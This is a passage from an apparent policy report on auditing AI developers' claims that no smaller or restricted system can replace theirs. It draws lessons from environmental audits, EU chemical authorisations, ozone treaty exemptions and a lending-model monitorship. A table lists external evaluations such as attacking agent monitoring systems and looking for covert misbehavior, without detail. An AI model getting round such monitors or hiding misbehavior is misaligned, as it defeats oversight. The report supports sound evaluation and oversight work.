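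The agreement also restricts what Apollo can publish from interviews. If an engineer told a reviewer that a smaller refund model had worked, the reviewer could publish this only if OpenAI formally confirmed it or the reviewer established it independently. If OpenAI refused to confirm it, the reviewer could say so. This is a reasonable protection against gossip, and a reviewer with the refund records could test the claim by building the model. But engineers may be reluctant to talk. OpenAI had recently dismissed three safety researchers, ostensibly for improperly sharing information during an outside collaboration. All three argue that the new terms make it easy for the company to hide things.

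By the start of December, the position was as follows:

| Developer | Evaluators | Work | Stage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | One METR employee, for three weeks | Attacking the agent monitoring system | Finished |
| OpenAI | One METR and one Redwood employee, for three weeks | Attacking the agent monitoring system | Finished |
| OpenAI | Two METR employees and one from Redwood, for six days | Investigating the Hugging Face attack | Finished |
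| Anthropic | Six METR employees | Assessing risks, incidents and safety practices | Access granted in October |
| Anthropic | Accenture | Testing models and safeguards | Announced in September |
| OpenAI | Six people from Apollo, for four months | Looking for covert misbehavior | Agreed in November |
| OpenAI | METR, Transluce and Goodfire | Separate studies of training, tests and model internals | Agreed in November |

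None of these projects set out to discover whether a smaller or more restricted system could replace the developer's own.

### The auditor in the White House accord

*Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes a voluntary agreement on internal controls, audits and board oversight that President Trump and six AI companies signed on 29 September. Under the accord, each company works with an independent external auditor or evaluator, who assesses whether its controls, monitoring and detection systems work as intended. An independent committee of the company's board receives the findings and makes sure the company fixes any problems.

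Business Standard's *US AI accord* notes that the accord does not create a common government-appointed auditor or specify a testing method. Each company can therefore choose its own auditor and negotiate the terms, much as OpenAI did in November. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* quotes OpenAI as saying that the resulting assessments also support its commitments under the accord.

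Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, asks who will audit the auditors. This is a good question, though she has an interest in the answer because her company sells AI assurance services. An auditor could also comply fully with the accord without considering an infeasibility claim. For the refund agent, the auditor might check that the filter for planted instructions works, but would have no reason to ask whether the agent needs internet access.

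### The Gujarat experiment

The best evidence on what happens when companies choose and pay their own auditors comes from India. Gujarat requires many polluting plants to have an annual environmental audit by a private firm. Traditionally, each plant hired and paid its own auditor. *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone, Pande and Ryan, 2013) reports a two-year test of an alternative, conducted with the state's pollution regulator.

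They took 473 plants and randomly assigned about half of them to a new system, which differed from the old one in four ways:

1. The plant could no longer choose its auditor, because the researchers assigned one at random.
2. A central pool paid the auditor a fixed fee, high enough to cover a proper audit.
3. Independent engineers returned to a random sample of plants soon after the audit and repeated the pollution readings. These visits are called back-checks.
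4. In the second year, auditors earned more if their readings were close to those from the back-checks.

Under the old system, auditors reported that 7% of plants exceeded the limit for particulates (fine particles of dust and soot), when the real figure was 59%. A suspicious number of their readings fell just under the limit. Under the new system, auditors were 80% less likely to falsely report that a plant complied. The plants also reduced their pollution by an average of 0.21 standard deviations, and most of that reduction came from the worst polluters.

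Some audit firms worked under both systems and reported more honestly under the new one, so the problem was mostly the arrangement rather than a few dishonest auditors. But Duflo and her colleagues introduced the changes as a package, so the experiment does not show how much random assignment would achieve without back-checks, or whether the higher fee accounted for much of the improvement.

*Monitoring Global Supply Chains* (Short, Toffel and Hugill, 2016), a study of nearly 17,000 audits of working conditions at suppliers' factories, supports two parts of the package. Auditors reported fewer violations when the factory paid for the audit and when one of them had audited the factory before. The study was observational, so other differences between the factories may explain some of the pattern.

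### What carries over to AI

An AI auditor has much the same incentive. A developer that has just paid $308,000 for a review would prefer the auditor to find that the smaller refund system does not work, and it can hire someone else next time if the auditor finds otherwise. In the earlier example, a reviewer who audited half of all claims and detected 60% of the false ones it audited had a 30% chance of catching a false claim, just above the 29% needed to deter one. If the auditor keeps quiet about even one in ten of the false claims it detects, that chance falls to 27%, which is too low to deter a false claim.

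Random assignment is harder in AI because so few auditors are qualified. If only four firms could review the refund claim, a developer that filed once a year would get each firm about once every four years, and all four would know that the developer might hire them for other work. The draw would also have to be limited to firms with the right specialty, since a firm that understands refunds may know nothing about X-rays.

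The biggest difference is that back-checks would be less conclusive for AI. In Gujarat, an engineer could measure the same chimney again and compare the two readings. If a second AI team also fails to build a working alternative, it may have made the same mistakes as the first. If it succeeds, the first team may have been honest but less skilled. Back-checks of infeasibility reviews would therefore be better at finding weak auditors than at proving dishonesty, which is still useful for deciding which firms get more work.

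Having a second team repeat some reviews need not be very expensive. Repeating one in five would add about $62,000 to the average cost of a refund review. For harder tasks, the second team could read the first team's logs, then spend a few weeks on whatever the first team neglected.

The researchers' letter would forbid any reward contingent on an evaluator's findings, which rules out paying auditors extra for rejecting claims. An accuracy bonus for results that survive a back-check seems more defensible, but it could still reward a team for failing in the same way as its checkers. It would be safer to limit the bonus to results that someone can measure again, such as each system's score on hidden cases.

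### Comparing the remedies

Brundage and colleagues recommend several of these protections for AI audits, including disclosure of financial ties, standard terms that stop companies from shopping for favorable auditors, and cooling-off periods for people moving between industry and audit jobs in either direction. They also call for urgent work on alternatives to having the company pay its auditor directly.

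| Remedy | How it helps | Main weakness for infeasibility reviews |
|---|---|---|
| Central payment | An auditor does not lose its fee by annoying the developer | The developer can still offer other business |
| Random assignment | The developer can't choose a lenient auditor | Few auditors are qualified |
| Back-checks | Auditors risk exposure if their work is poor | Two teams can miss the same alternative |
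| Cooling-off periods | Reviewers have less reason to please a future employer | Good engineers may not take the job |
| Rotation | Reviewers don't get too friendly with one company | New reviewers must learn its systems again |
| Refusing payment | The evaluator has no fee to protect | It still depends on donors and on the developer's cooperation |

Under a two-year cooling-off period, an AI engineer who stayed in a $195,000 public job instead of accepting an offer of $1 million a year would give up about $1.6 million. The AI Office already has trouble hiring, and such a rule would make it harder. A narrower rule could bar reviewers for six months from joining a company whose claim they reviewed. That would block the most obvious exchanges of a favorable review for a job, while leaving reviewers free to work elsewhere.

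The nuclear industry's seven-year limit is far too long for AI, where a company's people and systems can change completely within two years. Replacing half of an embedded team each year would break up close relationships while keeping someone on the team who knows where the company stores its trial records.

Industry funding need not destroy an auditor's independence. US nuclear plants and national banks pay most of the cost of their own supervision through fees, but they don't choose their inspectors or negotiate the scope of each visit. Reuters notes that Anthropic and OpenAI currently choose who reviews them. Taking that choice away from AI developers is therefore probably more urgent than finding other funding.

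METR has gone furthest in refusing payment for its risk assessments. It raised donor commitments of about $71 million in the six months to August 2026, enough in principle to pay for around 230 refund reviews. But the Straits Times reports that critics, including the former White House adviser David Sacks, doubt that METR is independent, since it has links to people who work for Anthropic or have invested in it. According to METR, none of its money comes from AI companies or the executives who run them.

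METR does accept access and free tokens from developers. Free tokens for all 11,000 runs of the refund test would be worth $44,000 at the lower price and $3.3 million at the higher one. A reviewer with enough money could buy most of those tokens, but not the trial records. Refusing a fee removed only part of the pressure on METR, because its need for good relations with companies still affected how hard it fought redactions.

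A legal right to see the trial records would remove much of the remaining problem. The AI Office may not have that right, but it would have most of the Gujarat system if it chose auditors at random, paid them itself and sent a second team to repeat a sample of their work.

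## How other regulators have judged claims that no alternative exists

Regulators of chemicals, pesticides and cars have ruled on infeasibility claims for decades. The European Commission accepted a claim about paint pigments that it later had to reject. Governments cut back farmers' claims year after year under a treaty on the ozone layer. California accepted a claim about car batteries that still looks mostly right.

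### How the EU authorises hazardous chemicals

Under REACH, the EU's main chemicals law, companies need the European Commission's permission to keep using certain very hazardous substances after a set date. A company that can't show it adequately controls the risk must show that the benefits of using the substance outweigh the risk and that no suitable alternative exists. To support the claim about alternatives, the company must submit an analysis covering their risks, whether they are technically and economically feasible, and any research it is doing to find a substitute.

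The European Chemicals Agency then asks the public for information about alternatives, which gives competitors a chance to object. One of the agency's committees assesses the risks to health and the environment, and another, the Committee for Socio-economic Analysis (SEAC), assesses the alternatives and weighs the benefits against the risks. Member states nominate SEAC's members, who work mostly from documents and do not test substitutes themselves. The Commission drafts a decision, the member states vote on it, and the Commission adopts it.

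### The lead chromate case

In November 2013, a representative of the pigment maker Dominion Colour Corporation applied to keep selling two pigments, a yellow and a red, that contain lead and a carcinogenic form of chromium. The application covered six uses in paints, plastics and road markings, with examples ranging from steel bridges and cranes to boot covers for cars. Such a broad application is hard to defend, because evidence that cranes need a pigment doesn't show that boot covers need it too.

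SEAC agreed that the company's customers had no suitable alternatives. It recommended reviewing the permission after 12 years for four of the uses and after seven years for the other two.

The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Decision of 7.9.2016 granting an authorisation* (2016) mentions difficulties in "fully ascertaining" that no feasible alternatives existed across all six uses. The Commission shortened the review periods to seven and four years but still authorised all six uses. It required that customers use the pigments only where nothing else would give the performance they needed, and it gave them until June 2017 to explain in detail why they needed the pigments.

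The customers were therefore judging the infeasibility claim themselves, even though they wanted to keep buying the pigments. An AI regulator would make the same mistake if it let retailers use the frontier refund agent "only where necessary" and left each retailer to decide when it was necessary.

There was already good evidence against the claim. According to the Court of Justice of the European Union's *Commission v Sweden* (2021), one participant in the public consultation had offered evidence that, under certain conditions, alternatives were on sale in the EU for every use in the application. Two member states and Norway said they did not use the pigments in yellow road paint, and one of those member states had banned them from road markings 20 years earlier. Even so, 23 member states voted for the Commission's draft, three voted against and two abstained.

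Sweden was one of the three, and it sued the Commission in November 2016. The European Environmental Bureau's *Court of Justice* (2019), a statement from a network of campaign groups, says that such paints had disappeared from Sweden 30 years before. The Swedish Chemicals Agency's *The Court of Justice of the European Union supports Sweden* says that the agency supplied facts to the Swedish government throughout the case. A small AI company disputing a rival's infeasibility claim would rarely have help from a national regulator's experts.

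### What the courts said about uncertainty

The EU's General Court annulled the permission in March 2019, and the Court of Justice upheld that judgment in February 2021. Both courts put the burden of proof on the applicant. If the Commission has examined all the evidence and the applicant hasn't shown that no suitable alternative exists, the Commission must refuse permission.

The law group ClientEarth and the campaign group ChemSec went through the 2019 judgment paragraph by paragraph. ClientEarth's *A Fresh Coat of Paint on the Analysis of Alternatives* explains that SEAC must reach a conclusion rather than simply list the arguments on each side, particularly when they conflict. If the applicant can't answer its critics convincingly, SEAC should conclude that the applicant has failed to prove its case, even if the critics haven't proved that an alternative works.

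The Commission argued that this standard was impossible to meet, since new information can always overturn a scientific assessment. The Court of Justice replied that the standard did not require absolute certainty. The Commission may grant permission if it has examined the matter in detail, has enough reliable evidence, and the remaining uncertainties are negligible. But it may not grant permission first and ask for the missing evidence afterwards.

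This rule is workable for AI. The earlier test of 300 refund claims was inconclusive at a 6-point margin, so the developer's infeasibility claim would fail. With 3,000 refund claims and a 2-point margin, the alternative clearly fell short. A reviewer who was satisfied with the elicitation could then uphold the infeasibility claim, even though a better engineer might later prove it wrong.

The Commission also argued that it had never really been in doubt. It accepted that alternatives were on the market but said they performed worse than the pigments, and it had decided to allow no loss of performance. The Court of Justice of the European Union answered that a decision made on this basis would be unlawful. The purpose of REACH is to replace dangerous substances, and requiring replacements to perform at least as well would often prevent that.

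An AI regulator that set a performance margin of zero would have to accept nearly every infeasibility claim, because a frontier model will usually be at least slightly better than a smaller one at something.

The courts did not say how large the margin should be. The Commission had argued that it had discretion to choose the acceptable loss, and the judgment leaves it considerable room to do so, as long as it doesn't set that loss at zero in principle.

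### What changed in later reviews

Before 2019, reviewers asked mainly whether an alternative would work for the applicant and its customers. Under the European Commission's *Assessment of Alternatives* (2020), they also ask whether a suitable alternative is available in the EU in general. A suitable alternative must be safer, technically and economically feasible, available in sufficient quantity, and workable outside a laboratory.

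Sometimes an alternative is available in general but not feasible for the applicant. The applicant can still get permission, but only if the benefits outweigh the risk and the applicant submits a substitution plan, which sets out how and by when it will switch. This would suit a refund developer whose competitors already use small models but whose own software would take nine months to adapt. The developer could keep its agent for those nine months. A regulator could detect a missed deadline much more easily than a false statement about feasibility.

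The Commission reconsidered the lead chromate application under the new approach and refused it. By then, permission for the two uses with the shorter review period had lapsed because the company had not applied to renew it. For the other four, the European Commission's *Commission Implementing Decision of 17.3.2022 refusing an authorisation* (2022) rejects SEAC's conclusion. Other producers had said in detail that they were selling alternatives for the same uses and that their customers accepted them. Companies in some member states had switched to alternatives decades earlier. Neither SEAC nor the applicant had properly explained why those alternatives would be unsuitable.

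None of this evidence came from a laboratory, and much of it was available when the Commission first said yes, because the public consultation had taken place before SEAC gave its opinion in December 2014. Afterwards, the Commission mostly changed how it treated doubt. More experts might have helped SEAC, but a reviewer with ordinary skills could have asked why Swedish companies managed without the pigments.

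The 2022 decision also contains a more sensible test of performance. An alternative that performs worse can still be feasible if the applicant or its customers could cope with the loss through reasonable extra effort. For example, a retailer could pass difficult refund claims to staff.

The refusal came more than eight years after the application and only two months before the original permission for those four uses would have expired. The 2016 decision had capped sales at 3,000 tonnes a year for the two pigments together, so the company could legally have sold about 16,500 tonnes between the approval and the refusal.

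It is hard to tell how much stricter the Commission has become. In March 2019, the European Environmental Bureau counted 185 authorisations and said that the Commission had approved every request it received. Agence Europe's *EU Court of Justice annuls authorisation for use of chromium trioxide* reports that the Court annulled another authorisation, for chromium trioxide, in April 2023. The Commission had granted it at the end of 2020, more than a year after the first lead chromate judgment. The Commission still approves some uses of chromium trioxide for limited periods, including one at an Italian company in February 2026.

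#### Reform in 2026

The Commission had planned to revise REACH, partly to reduce the number of individual applications. Agence Europe's *Revision of REACH regulation will be guided by “speeding up procedures”* quotes the commissioner Stéphane Séjourné as wanting "fewer individual authorisations and more global restrictions". But the Commission's scrutiny board rejected the first version in September 2025, and the Commission abandoned the proposal in April 2026. The National Law Review's *Commission Officially Sets Aside Plans for a Full Revision of REACH* (2026) says that changes to the authorisation procedure no longer appear to be under consideration. The Commission can still amend the law's technical annexes.

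A restriction bans a substance for everyone and lists the exceptions in the ban itself. This saves regulators from reviewing hundreds of applications, but they need to know a great deal about every use. SEAC ran into this problem with PFAS, a large family of long-lasting chemicals. Greenberg Traurig's *EU-Wide PFAS Restrictions Move Forward Under REACH* (2026), a law firm's summary, reports that SEAC's final opinion of 19 November supports a general ban with exceptions, but that gaps in the data kept the committee from specifying all of them. SEAC had not assessed eight sectors in detail, including printing, machinery and military uses, so it recommended exempting every use in those sectors until someone evaluates them.

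This looks a lot like approving first and checking later, although the legal procedure is different. A flat ban on AI agents that combine internet access with control of customer accounts could have the same weakness, because companies would ask for exceptions and someone would have to judge the requests.

### Methyl bromide and the annual review

Strawberry and tomato growers used to inject methyl bromide, a toxic gas, into the soil to kill pests before planting. The gas damages the ozone layer, so developed countries agreed under a treaty, the Montreal Protocol, to end most production and imports by 2005. A government could still request a critical-use exemption for its growers.

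The treaty countries had set the conditions in 1997. A government had to show that losing the gas would significantly disrupt the market and that its growers had no technically and economically feasible alternative. It also had to show that growers were keeping their use and emissions to a minimum, and that there was a serious effort to develop and approve substitutes. An AI developer that never tried a smaller model would fail that last condition, even if it sincerely believed that none would work.

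A standing committee, the Methyl Bromide Technical Options Committee, reviewed the requests. Its members included agronomists, plant disease specialists, fumigation experts and economists from many countries. They worked from field trials, published research and cost data that the governments supplied. They could recommend the full amount, a smaller amount or nothing, or report that they had too little information to judge.

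The smaller amount was often the most useful answer. Growers can use a lower dose if they cover treated soil with plastic film that holds in more of the gas. If a request assumed ordinary film, the committee could recalculate it with the better film and recommend less. A reviewer could likewise allow the refund agent to use the frontier model only for the few claims that need it, with a smaller system settling the rest.

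The committee regularly recommended less than governments requested. The treaty countries made the final decision at their annual meeting and usually stayed close to the committee's advice. For 2008, the United States asked for roughly 6,400 tonnes and received about 5,400. Its exemption fell from around 9,500 tonnes in 2005 to about 235 tonnes in 2016, the last year it had one.

These figures show that growers found ways to manage with far less, but not that each year's exemption was the right size. EU countries also received large exemptions at first but stopped using them after 2008, so Spanish and Italian growers gave up the gas about eight years before the last Californian strawberry growers did. The US may have claimed too much, but state rules did make switching harder for the Californians by limiting how much of a leading substitute they could apply in any one area.

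Some substitutes also had safety problems. Methyl iodide works much like methyl bromide and does very little harm to the ozone layer, but it is highly toxic to people. US regulators approved it in 2007 and California followed in 2010. After protests and a lawsuit, the manufacturer withdrew it from the US market in 2012. Similarly, a small AI model could handle refunds well but be easier for fraudsters to trick, so a reviewer should test whether the model is safer before counting it as an alternative.

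#### Industry ties and the limits of the committee's power

Some of the committee's members worked for or advised companies and growers with an interest in fumigants. This was partly unavoidable, since people who know how a fumigant behaves in wet clay often learned it in the industry. Members had to declare their interests, but a declaration doesn't remove bias. The sociologist Brian Gareau argues more broadly in *From Precaution to Profit* (2013) that the exemption process gave too much weight to the economic interests of American growers.

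Gareau's criticism is partly persuasive. The conditions encouraged economic arguments, and the growers had the best data on their own costs. But the committee often recommended cuts, which it probably would not have done if it had served only the industry. Its members also came from many countries, and experts from countries that had already stopped using the gas had little reason to accept that others could not.

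The committee could not enforce its recommendations. A country could bargain at the annual meeting for more than the committee had recommended. In 2004 the treaty countries had to hold a special session because they had failed to agree on the first exemptions. In 2006, a US appeals court ruled that the countries' later decisions under the treaty were not law that American courts could enforce against the Environmental Protection Agency. The system therefore depended on governments being willing to cooperate, much as AISI depends on AI companies being willing to.

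### California's battery panel

In 1990, the California Air Resources Board, the state's air pollution regulator, ordered the seven largest carmakers to ensure that zero-emission vehicles made up 2% of their California sales in 1998, 5% in 2001 and 10% in 2003. In practice this meant battery-electric cars. The carmakers said the batteries would not be good enough in time.

The board asked a panel of four battery and energy specialists to investigate. They visited or questioned battery developers and carmakers in North America, Europe and Japan, some of which shared confidential information. Their report, *Performance and Availability of Batteries for Electric Vehicles* (Kalhammer, Kozawa and colleagues, 1995), concluded that only lead-acid batteries, which gave cars a short range, would be ready for 1998. More advanced types, such as nickel-metal hydride, might reach commercial production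 in 2000 or 2001 if development went well.

The panel answered the technical question, but the board still had to decide how much range buyers needed. A car with lead-acid batteries was possible in 1998, so the carmakers' claim was true only if buyers needed more range than those batteries could give. In March 1996, the board accepted that buyers did, dropped the sales quotas for 1998 to 2002 and kept the 10% quota for 2003. In return, the carmakers agreed to put up to 3,750 electric cars with advanced batteries on the road and to sell cleaner petrol cars across the country.

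The panel had been asked about affordable batteries in large quantities, and the early evidence that seemed to contradict it didn't show that those existed. In May 1996, a prototype from Solectria, a small Massachusetts company, drove more than 370 miles on one charge of its nickel-metal hydride batteries. Honda and Toyota offered electric cars with the same kind of battery from 1997, but only in small numbers. The later EU rule against counting laboratory successes makes the same distinction between a working prototype and an affordable supply in large quantities.

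A second panel reported in *Advanced Batteries for Electric Vehicles* (Anderman, Kalhammer and MacArthur, 2000) that nickel-metal hydride batteries by then performed fairly well but still cost too much. Electric cars did not sell in large numbers until the 2010s, and most of those used lithium-ion batteries. The first panel's forecast for 1998 therefore seems to have been sound.

Whether the board was right to relax the rule is harder to judge, because nobody can know what would have happened if it had kept the 2% quota. Keeping it might have produced better batteries sooner, but it might also have left dealers with expensive cars that few people wanted. Once the early quotas had gone, carmakers had less reason to invest in batteries, and slower progress would have made the panel look more accurate than it was.

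An AI reviewer usually has an easier job than the panel, which had to predict what several industries could manufacture three years later. A reviewer of the refund agent can download a small model and try it. The California approach would be more useful for a claim that depends on future work, such as a developer's statement that it needs two years to build a safer system.

### Comparing the reviews

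| | Lead chromate | Methyl bromide | California batteries |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who gave expert advice | SEAC, a standing committee | A standing committee specialising in one chemical | A panel of four, set up for the question |
| Who decided | European Commission, after a vote by member states | The treaty countries | The state regulator |
| Most useful evidence | Rivals' sales and other countries' experience | Field trials, cost data and other countries' experience | Confidential talks with battery makers and carmakers |
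| Length of relief | Seven or four years | Usually one year | Five years of quotas dropped |
| Outcome | Granted, annulled, then refused | Granted in part, in shrinking amounts | Claim upheld |

**Rivals' evidence** was most convincing when the rivals already had paying customers. The companies selling other pigments had an interest in the outcome, but the Commission could check their sales. Solectria's long drive was much weaker evidence of what a carmaker could sell. For the refund agent, a reviewer should take a competitor's small model seriously if several retailers already use it, but should still test it on hidden claims because those retailers may have simpler returns policies.

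Past industry forecasts are a poor guide to whether any single claim is true, as these cases show. The carmakers and the pigment company were both arguing in their own interests, but the carmakers were largely right about 1998, while the pigment company could not prove its case.

Standing panels learn from repetition. The methyl bromide committee saw similar requests every year, so it could notice when a grower repeated an old excuse or when a neighboring country had solved the problem. SEAC was also permanent, but it dealt with many chemicals and industries. An AI panel that reviewed only customer-service agents would probably catch more weak claims than one that covered every use of AI. However, its members would also get to know the same few developers very well, so some of them would need to be replaced periodically.

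Time-limited approvals worked best when the applicant had to make its full case again. A methyl bromide exemption ended after a year unless the government submitted new evidence. The seven-year permission for lead chromate was also temporary, but it was so long that the Commission used it as a substitute for resolving its doubts. AI approvals should be much shorter because small models improve quickly. One year might be a reasonable maximum, with an earlier review if a competitor submits a working alternative.

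The power to refuse applications made little difference while the Commission was unwilling to use it. The Commission could have rejected the lead chromate application in 2016, but it approved it and reconsidered only after Sweden sued. There may be no government as determined as Sweden's to challenge an AI developer's claim, so an AI law should let competitors and customers challenge accepted claims in court.

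It also matters what a company may do while it waits for a decision. Under REACH, a company that applies on time can keep selling until the Commission decides. Annulling the lead chromate permission would have removed the limits on quantity and revived the two uses that had lapsed, so the Court of Justice kept the old conditions in force until there was a new decision. Under the Montreal Protocol, by contrast, growers without an exemption could not get newly produced methyl bromide for the uses it would have covered. A developer that could keep its frontier agent in use throughout an eight-year review would get what it wanted for those eight years, even if the reviewer finally rejected its claim. If it had to switch off internet access or cap refunds until the reviewer decided, it would have a good reason to hand over its trial records quickly.

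## The Upstart case, in which an auditor built the alternative model

The EU's committee judged the lead pigments from documents, and California's battery panel mostly asked manufacturers what they could build. Between 2020 and 2024, a team of outside reviewers went further and built alternatives to the AI model used by Upstart, an American online lending platform. The model predicts whether people will repay their loans and helps set their interest rates. Upstart's partner banks made 1.3 million loans worth $11.8 billion in 2021, according to the federal consumer lending regulator, the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB, 2022).

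### The legal question

Under US fair-lending law, a lending practice can be illegal even if nobody meant to discriminate. This principle is called disparate impact, and Relman Colfax's *Fair Lending Monitorship of Upstart Network’s Lending Model* (2021) explains how to apply it to a credit model in three steps:

1. Does the model put a protected group, such as Black applicants, at a material disadvantage?
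2. If so, does it serve a legitimate business need, such as identifying people who are likely to repay?
3. If it does, could a less discriminatory alternative serve the same need?

A lender that has such an alternative must use it. The lender can answer that no fairer model is accurate enough. This is an infeasibility claim about a less discriminatory system rather than a smaller or more restricted one. In court, the plaintiff has to show that the alternative exists, which reverses the burden in EU chemicals law, so an inconclusive test favors the lender.

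### The agreement and the team

In February 2020, the Student Borrower Protection Center, an advocacy group, published a report on lenders that use information about applicants' education. The report concluded that people who had attended colleges serving mainly Black or Hispanic students paid more than otherwise similar applicants. Upstart disputed this. That December, it signed an agreement with the center and the NAACP Legal Defense Fund, a civil rights organization, to have the law firm Relman Colfax test its model as an independent monitor.

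The NAACP Legal Defense Fund's *Auditing Agreement* (2020) contains these terms:

- Upstart paid for the work, up to $1.75 million, and the fee did not depend on the findings. It could not dismiss the monitor without good cause.
- Upstart had to supply the data and documents that the tests required. It could keep back its source code and the details of its algorithm, except where the monitor considered them reasonably necessary.
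- The monitor had the final say over its reports but could not publish Upstart's specific test results or trade secrets.
- Upstart promised to adopt the monitor's recommendations within a commercially reasonable time. If it refused, the two advocacy groups could end the agreement and would be free to sue Upstart for discrimination, but they could not ask a court to enforce the promise.

The cap would have covered five of the cheaper refund reviews in the earlier example. Upstart's critics had a say in choosing the reviewer, and the reviewer later disagreed with Upstart on the most important question, so there is less reason for suspicion here than is usual when a company pays for its own review.

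The team had roughly the mix of skills that the refund test would require. Stephen Hayes led the lawyers, Syeed Mansur led the machine-learning specialists from Sentrana, and the statistician Bernard Siskin led a team from the consultancy BLDS.

### How the monitor searched

The monitor built a copy of the core of Upstart's model and experimented on it. When a candidate model looked promising, the team had it retrained inside Upstart's systems to check that the result held. The safeguards for confidential information made this work much slower than it would have been for Upstart's own staff or for a regulator working in private.

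To measure disadvantage, the monitor divided the approval rate for a protected group by the rate for a comparison group. For example, if a lender approved 45% of Black applicants and 60% of white applicants, the ratio would be 0.75. Lenders like Upstart usually don't know their applicants' race, so the monitor relied on estimates that Upstart supplied, based on surnames and where people lived. The monitor looked for alternative models whenever a ratio fell below 0.90. Only the ratio for Black applicants did, and the public reports do not give the exact figure.

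To search for alternative models, the team removed different combinations of variables from the model, adjusted the training settings to suit those that remained, and retrained it. They then scored each version on fairness and on Upstart's own measure of accuracy, an error score that covers both defaults and early repayments, with lower scores being better.

The third report in the series, Relman Colfax's *Fair Lending Monitorship of Upstart Network’s Lending Model* (2022), concentrates on two of the many candidates:

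| | Model 2 | Model 4 |
|---|---|---|
| Error score, compared with the current model | 4.8 points worse | 15.3 points worse |
| Approval ratio for Black applicants | Better | Better still, reaching at least 0.90 |
| Loan offers that applicants accept | Up 3.7% | Up 10.5% |
| Expected profit for lenders and investors | Down 3.6% | Down 12.2% |
| Monitor's view | Likely viable | Not recommended |

Model 2 was as good as the current model at predicting defaults alone. The profit figures assume that the current model's predictions are exactly right, but the monitor found that the model overestimated defaults, so the real loss could have been smaller. Readers outside the case can't judge whether 4.8 points is a lot, because the current model's score is confidential.

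### A model that changed during the review

Upstart updated its model before the monitor finished, so when the third report came out, 21 months after the agreement, Model 2 was an alternative to a model Upstart no longer used. The monitor therefore did not recommend adopting Model 2, and asked Upstart to run the same kind of search on its current and future models.

The federal regulator, the CFPB, also had trouble keeping up. It gave Upstart a "no-action letter" in 2017 and again in 2020, promising not to charge the company with fair-lending violations over its algorithm while the letter was in force. In return, Upstart had to report significant changes to the model before making them and regularly supply technical documentation, according to Consumer Finance Monitor's *CFPB issues new no action letter to Upstart* (2020).

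In April 2022, Upstart said it wanted to add a large number of new variables, and the CFPB wanted time to study them. Reg Report's *Bureau terminates lending firm’s ‘no action letter’ over fair lending laws* (2022) quotes Upstart's explanation that it had to respond to "the rapid pace of change in credit markets". Upstart asked to end the arrangement rather than wait for a review, and the CFPB ended it in June, which removed Upstart's legal protection.

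AI developers also change their models often, and the refund agent could easily be running on a new one before a four-month review ended. An AI law could keep the review's findings useful without barring updates. It could require the developer to keep the old version available for testing, and presume that a finding against the old version also applies to the new one unless the developer shows otherwise.

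### The dispute over the performance margin

Upstart and the monitor agreed that Model 2 scored slightly worse. They disagreed about whether that made it an inadequate substitute.

The monitor estimated the uncertainty in the current model's score as a standard error of 10 points. It proposed to accept any alternative whose average score fell within that range, provided that it did not cause new problems, such as a serious disparity for another group. Model 2 passed and Model 4 did not. The monitor argued that Upstart had already accepted performance anywhere in that range when it launched the current model.

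Upstart called this approach technically and statistically unsound. The company compares two models directly by training and testing both on the same sets of loans at least 15 times, then calculates the uncertainty in the gap between them. With this method, a gap of 4.8 points can be quite certain even if each model's own score varies by 10 points.

Relman Colfax's final report, *Fair Lending Monitorship of Upstart Network’s Lending Model* (2024), explains that other lenders sometimes accept a set drop in accuracy, such as 5% on a standard measure. Upstart also argued that its position was different because it depends on funding from banks and investors who care a great deal about accurate predictions. Its head of public policy, Nat Hoopes, told American Banker (*In AI-based lending, is there an accuracy vs. fairness tradeoff?*, 2024) that bank regulators had given no sign of being comfortable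 with less accurate credit models.

The monitor replied that a real gap can be too small to matter. It trained a simplified version of the current model and a fairer alternative on loans made before December 2018. On other loans from the same period, the alternative scored 8.9 points worse. On loans from early 2019, it scored only 0.4 points worse overall and did better on two of the five subsets. This is evidence that small differences can shrink when conditions change, but it comes from one quarter's loans. The monitor had also used later data to decide which variables to remove, so the alternative was not tested on entirely unseen loans.

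Upstart seems to have had the better statistical method, since comparing two models directly is the normal way to find out whether one is worse. Its own practice also suggests that small gaps mattered to it. It typically wanted a gain of at least 1 point before replacing a model, and Model 2 would have meant a loss of 4.8 points.

The monitor asked a better question, whether the gap matters, but the margin it used to answer it oddly shrinks as the test gets larger, because the uncertainty in a score shrinks. With 15 sets of results instead of five, the monitor's range would have been about 5 points instead of 10, and Model 2 would only just have passed. In the refund example, where the current agent settles 92% of claims correctly and the alternative 88%, the alternative would pass under the monitor's rule if tested on 30 claims but fail if tested on 300.

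Upstart's rule has a similar flaw, because a large enough test will detect even a trivial loss of accuracy, and the rule counts that loss against the alternative. The accuracy a lender needs doesn't depend on the number of loans in the test. It would have been more sensible to ask whether Upstart's partners could bear a 3.6% fall in expected profit, and how much approvals would have to improve to justify it. The monitor had those estimates but treated them as secondary because they relied on the current model being right.

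The agreement could not settle any of this. Upstart had promised to adopt alternatives that would "maintain the Model's predictiveness", but the agreement didn't specify how large a loss would break that condition. The monitor conceded that a court might require an alternative to be exactly as accurate as the current model, but thought a court or regulator might also require lenders to accept a bigger loss than the monitor had proposed. After long discussions, the parties declared an impasse in March 2024. Kareem Saleh, whose company tests lending models for fairness, told American Banker that "reasonable people could disagree" on the question.

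### Upstart's own alternative

Upstart adopted nearly all the monitor's other recommendations, including the 0.90 threshold and more thorough checks before every update. It also developed its own method for making the model fairer, called adversarial debiasing, which trains the model using feedback from a second model that detects disparities in the first one's results. Hoopes said this improved fairness without making the model less accurate.

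The monitor saw a summary of the results but did not validate them, because the parties had reached an impasse and the monitorship was ending. Citing operating costs, Upstart planned to use the new method to reduce disparities only when an approval ratio fell below 0.80, and to keep using a more traditional search between 0.80 and 0.90. The monitor recommended using the new method at any ratio below 0.90, if it worked. In a joint statement published by Upstart (2024), Hoopes said that the company's measures achieved the same fairness objectives as the monitor's. That may be true, but no one independent of Upstart has publicly confirmed it.

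A reviewer should therefore reserve some money and time to test whatever the developer proposes instead. If the refund agent's developer rejected the reviewer's small model but proposed a restricted version of its own model, that version might be the best available option.

More broadly, Relman Colfax worries that alternatives usually score a little worse because engineers have tuned the current model to do well on the chosen measure. If an alternative has to match that score exactly, lenders will rarely adopt one, and even elaborate testing "risks simply becoming window-dressing".

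### What a search can prove

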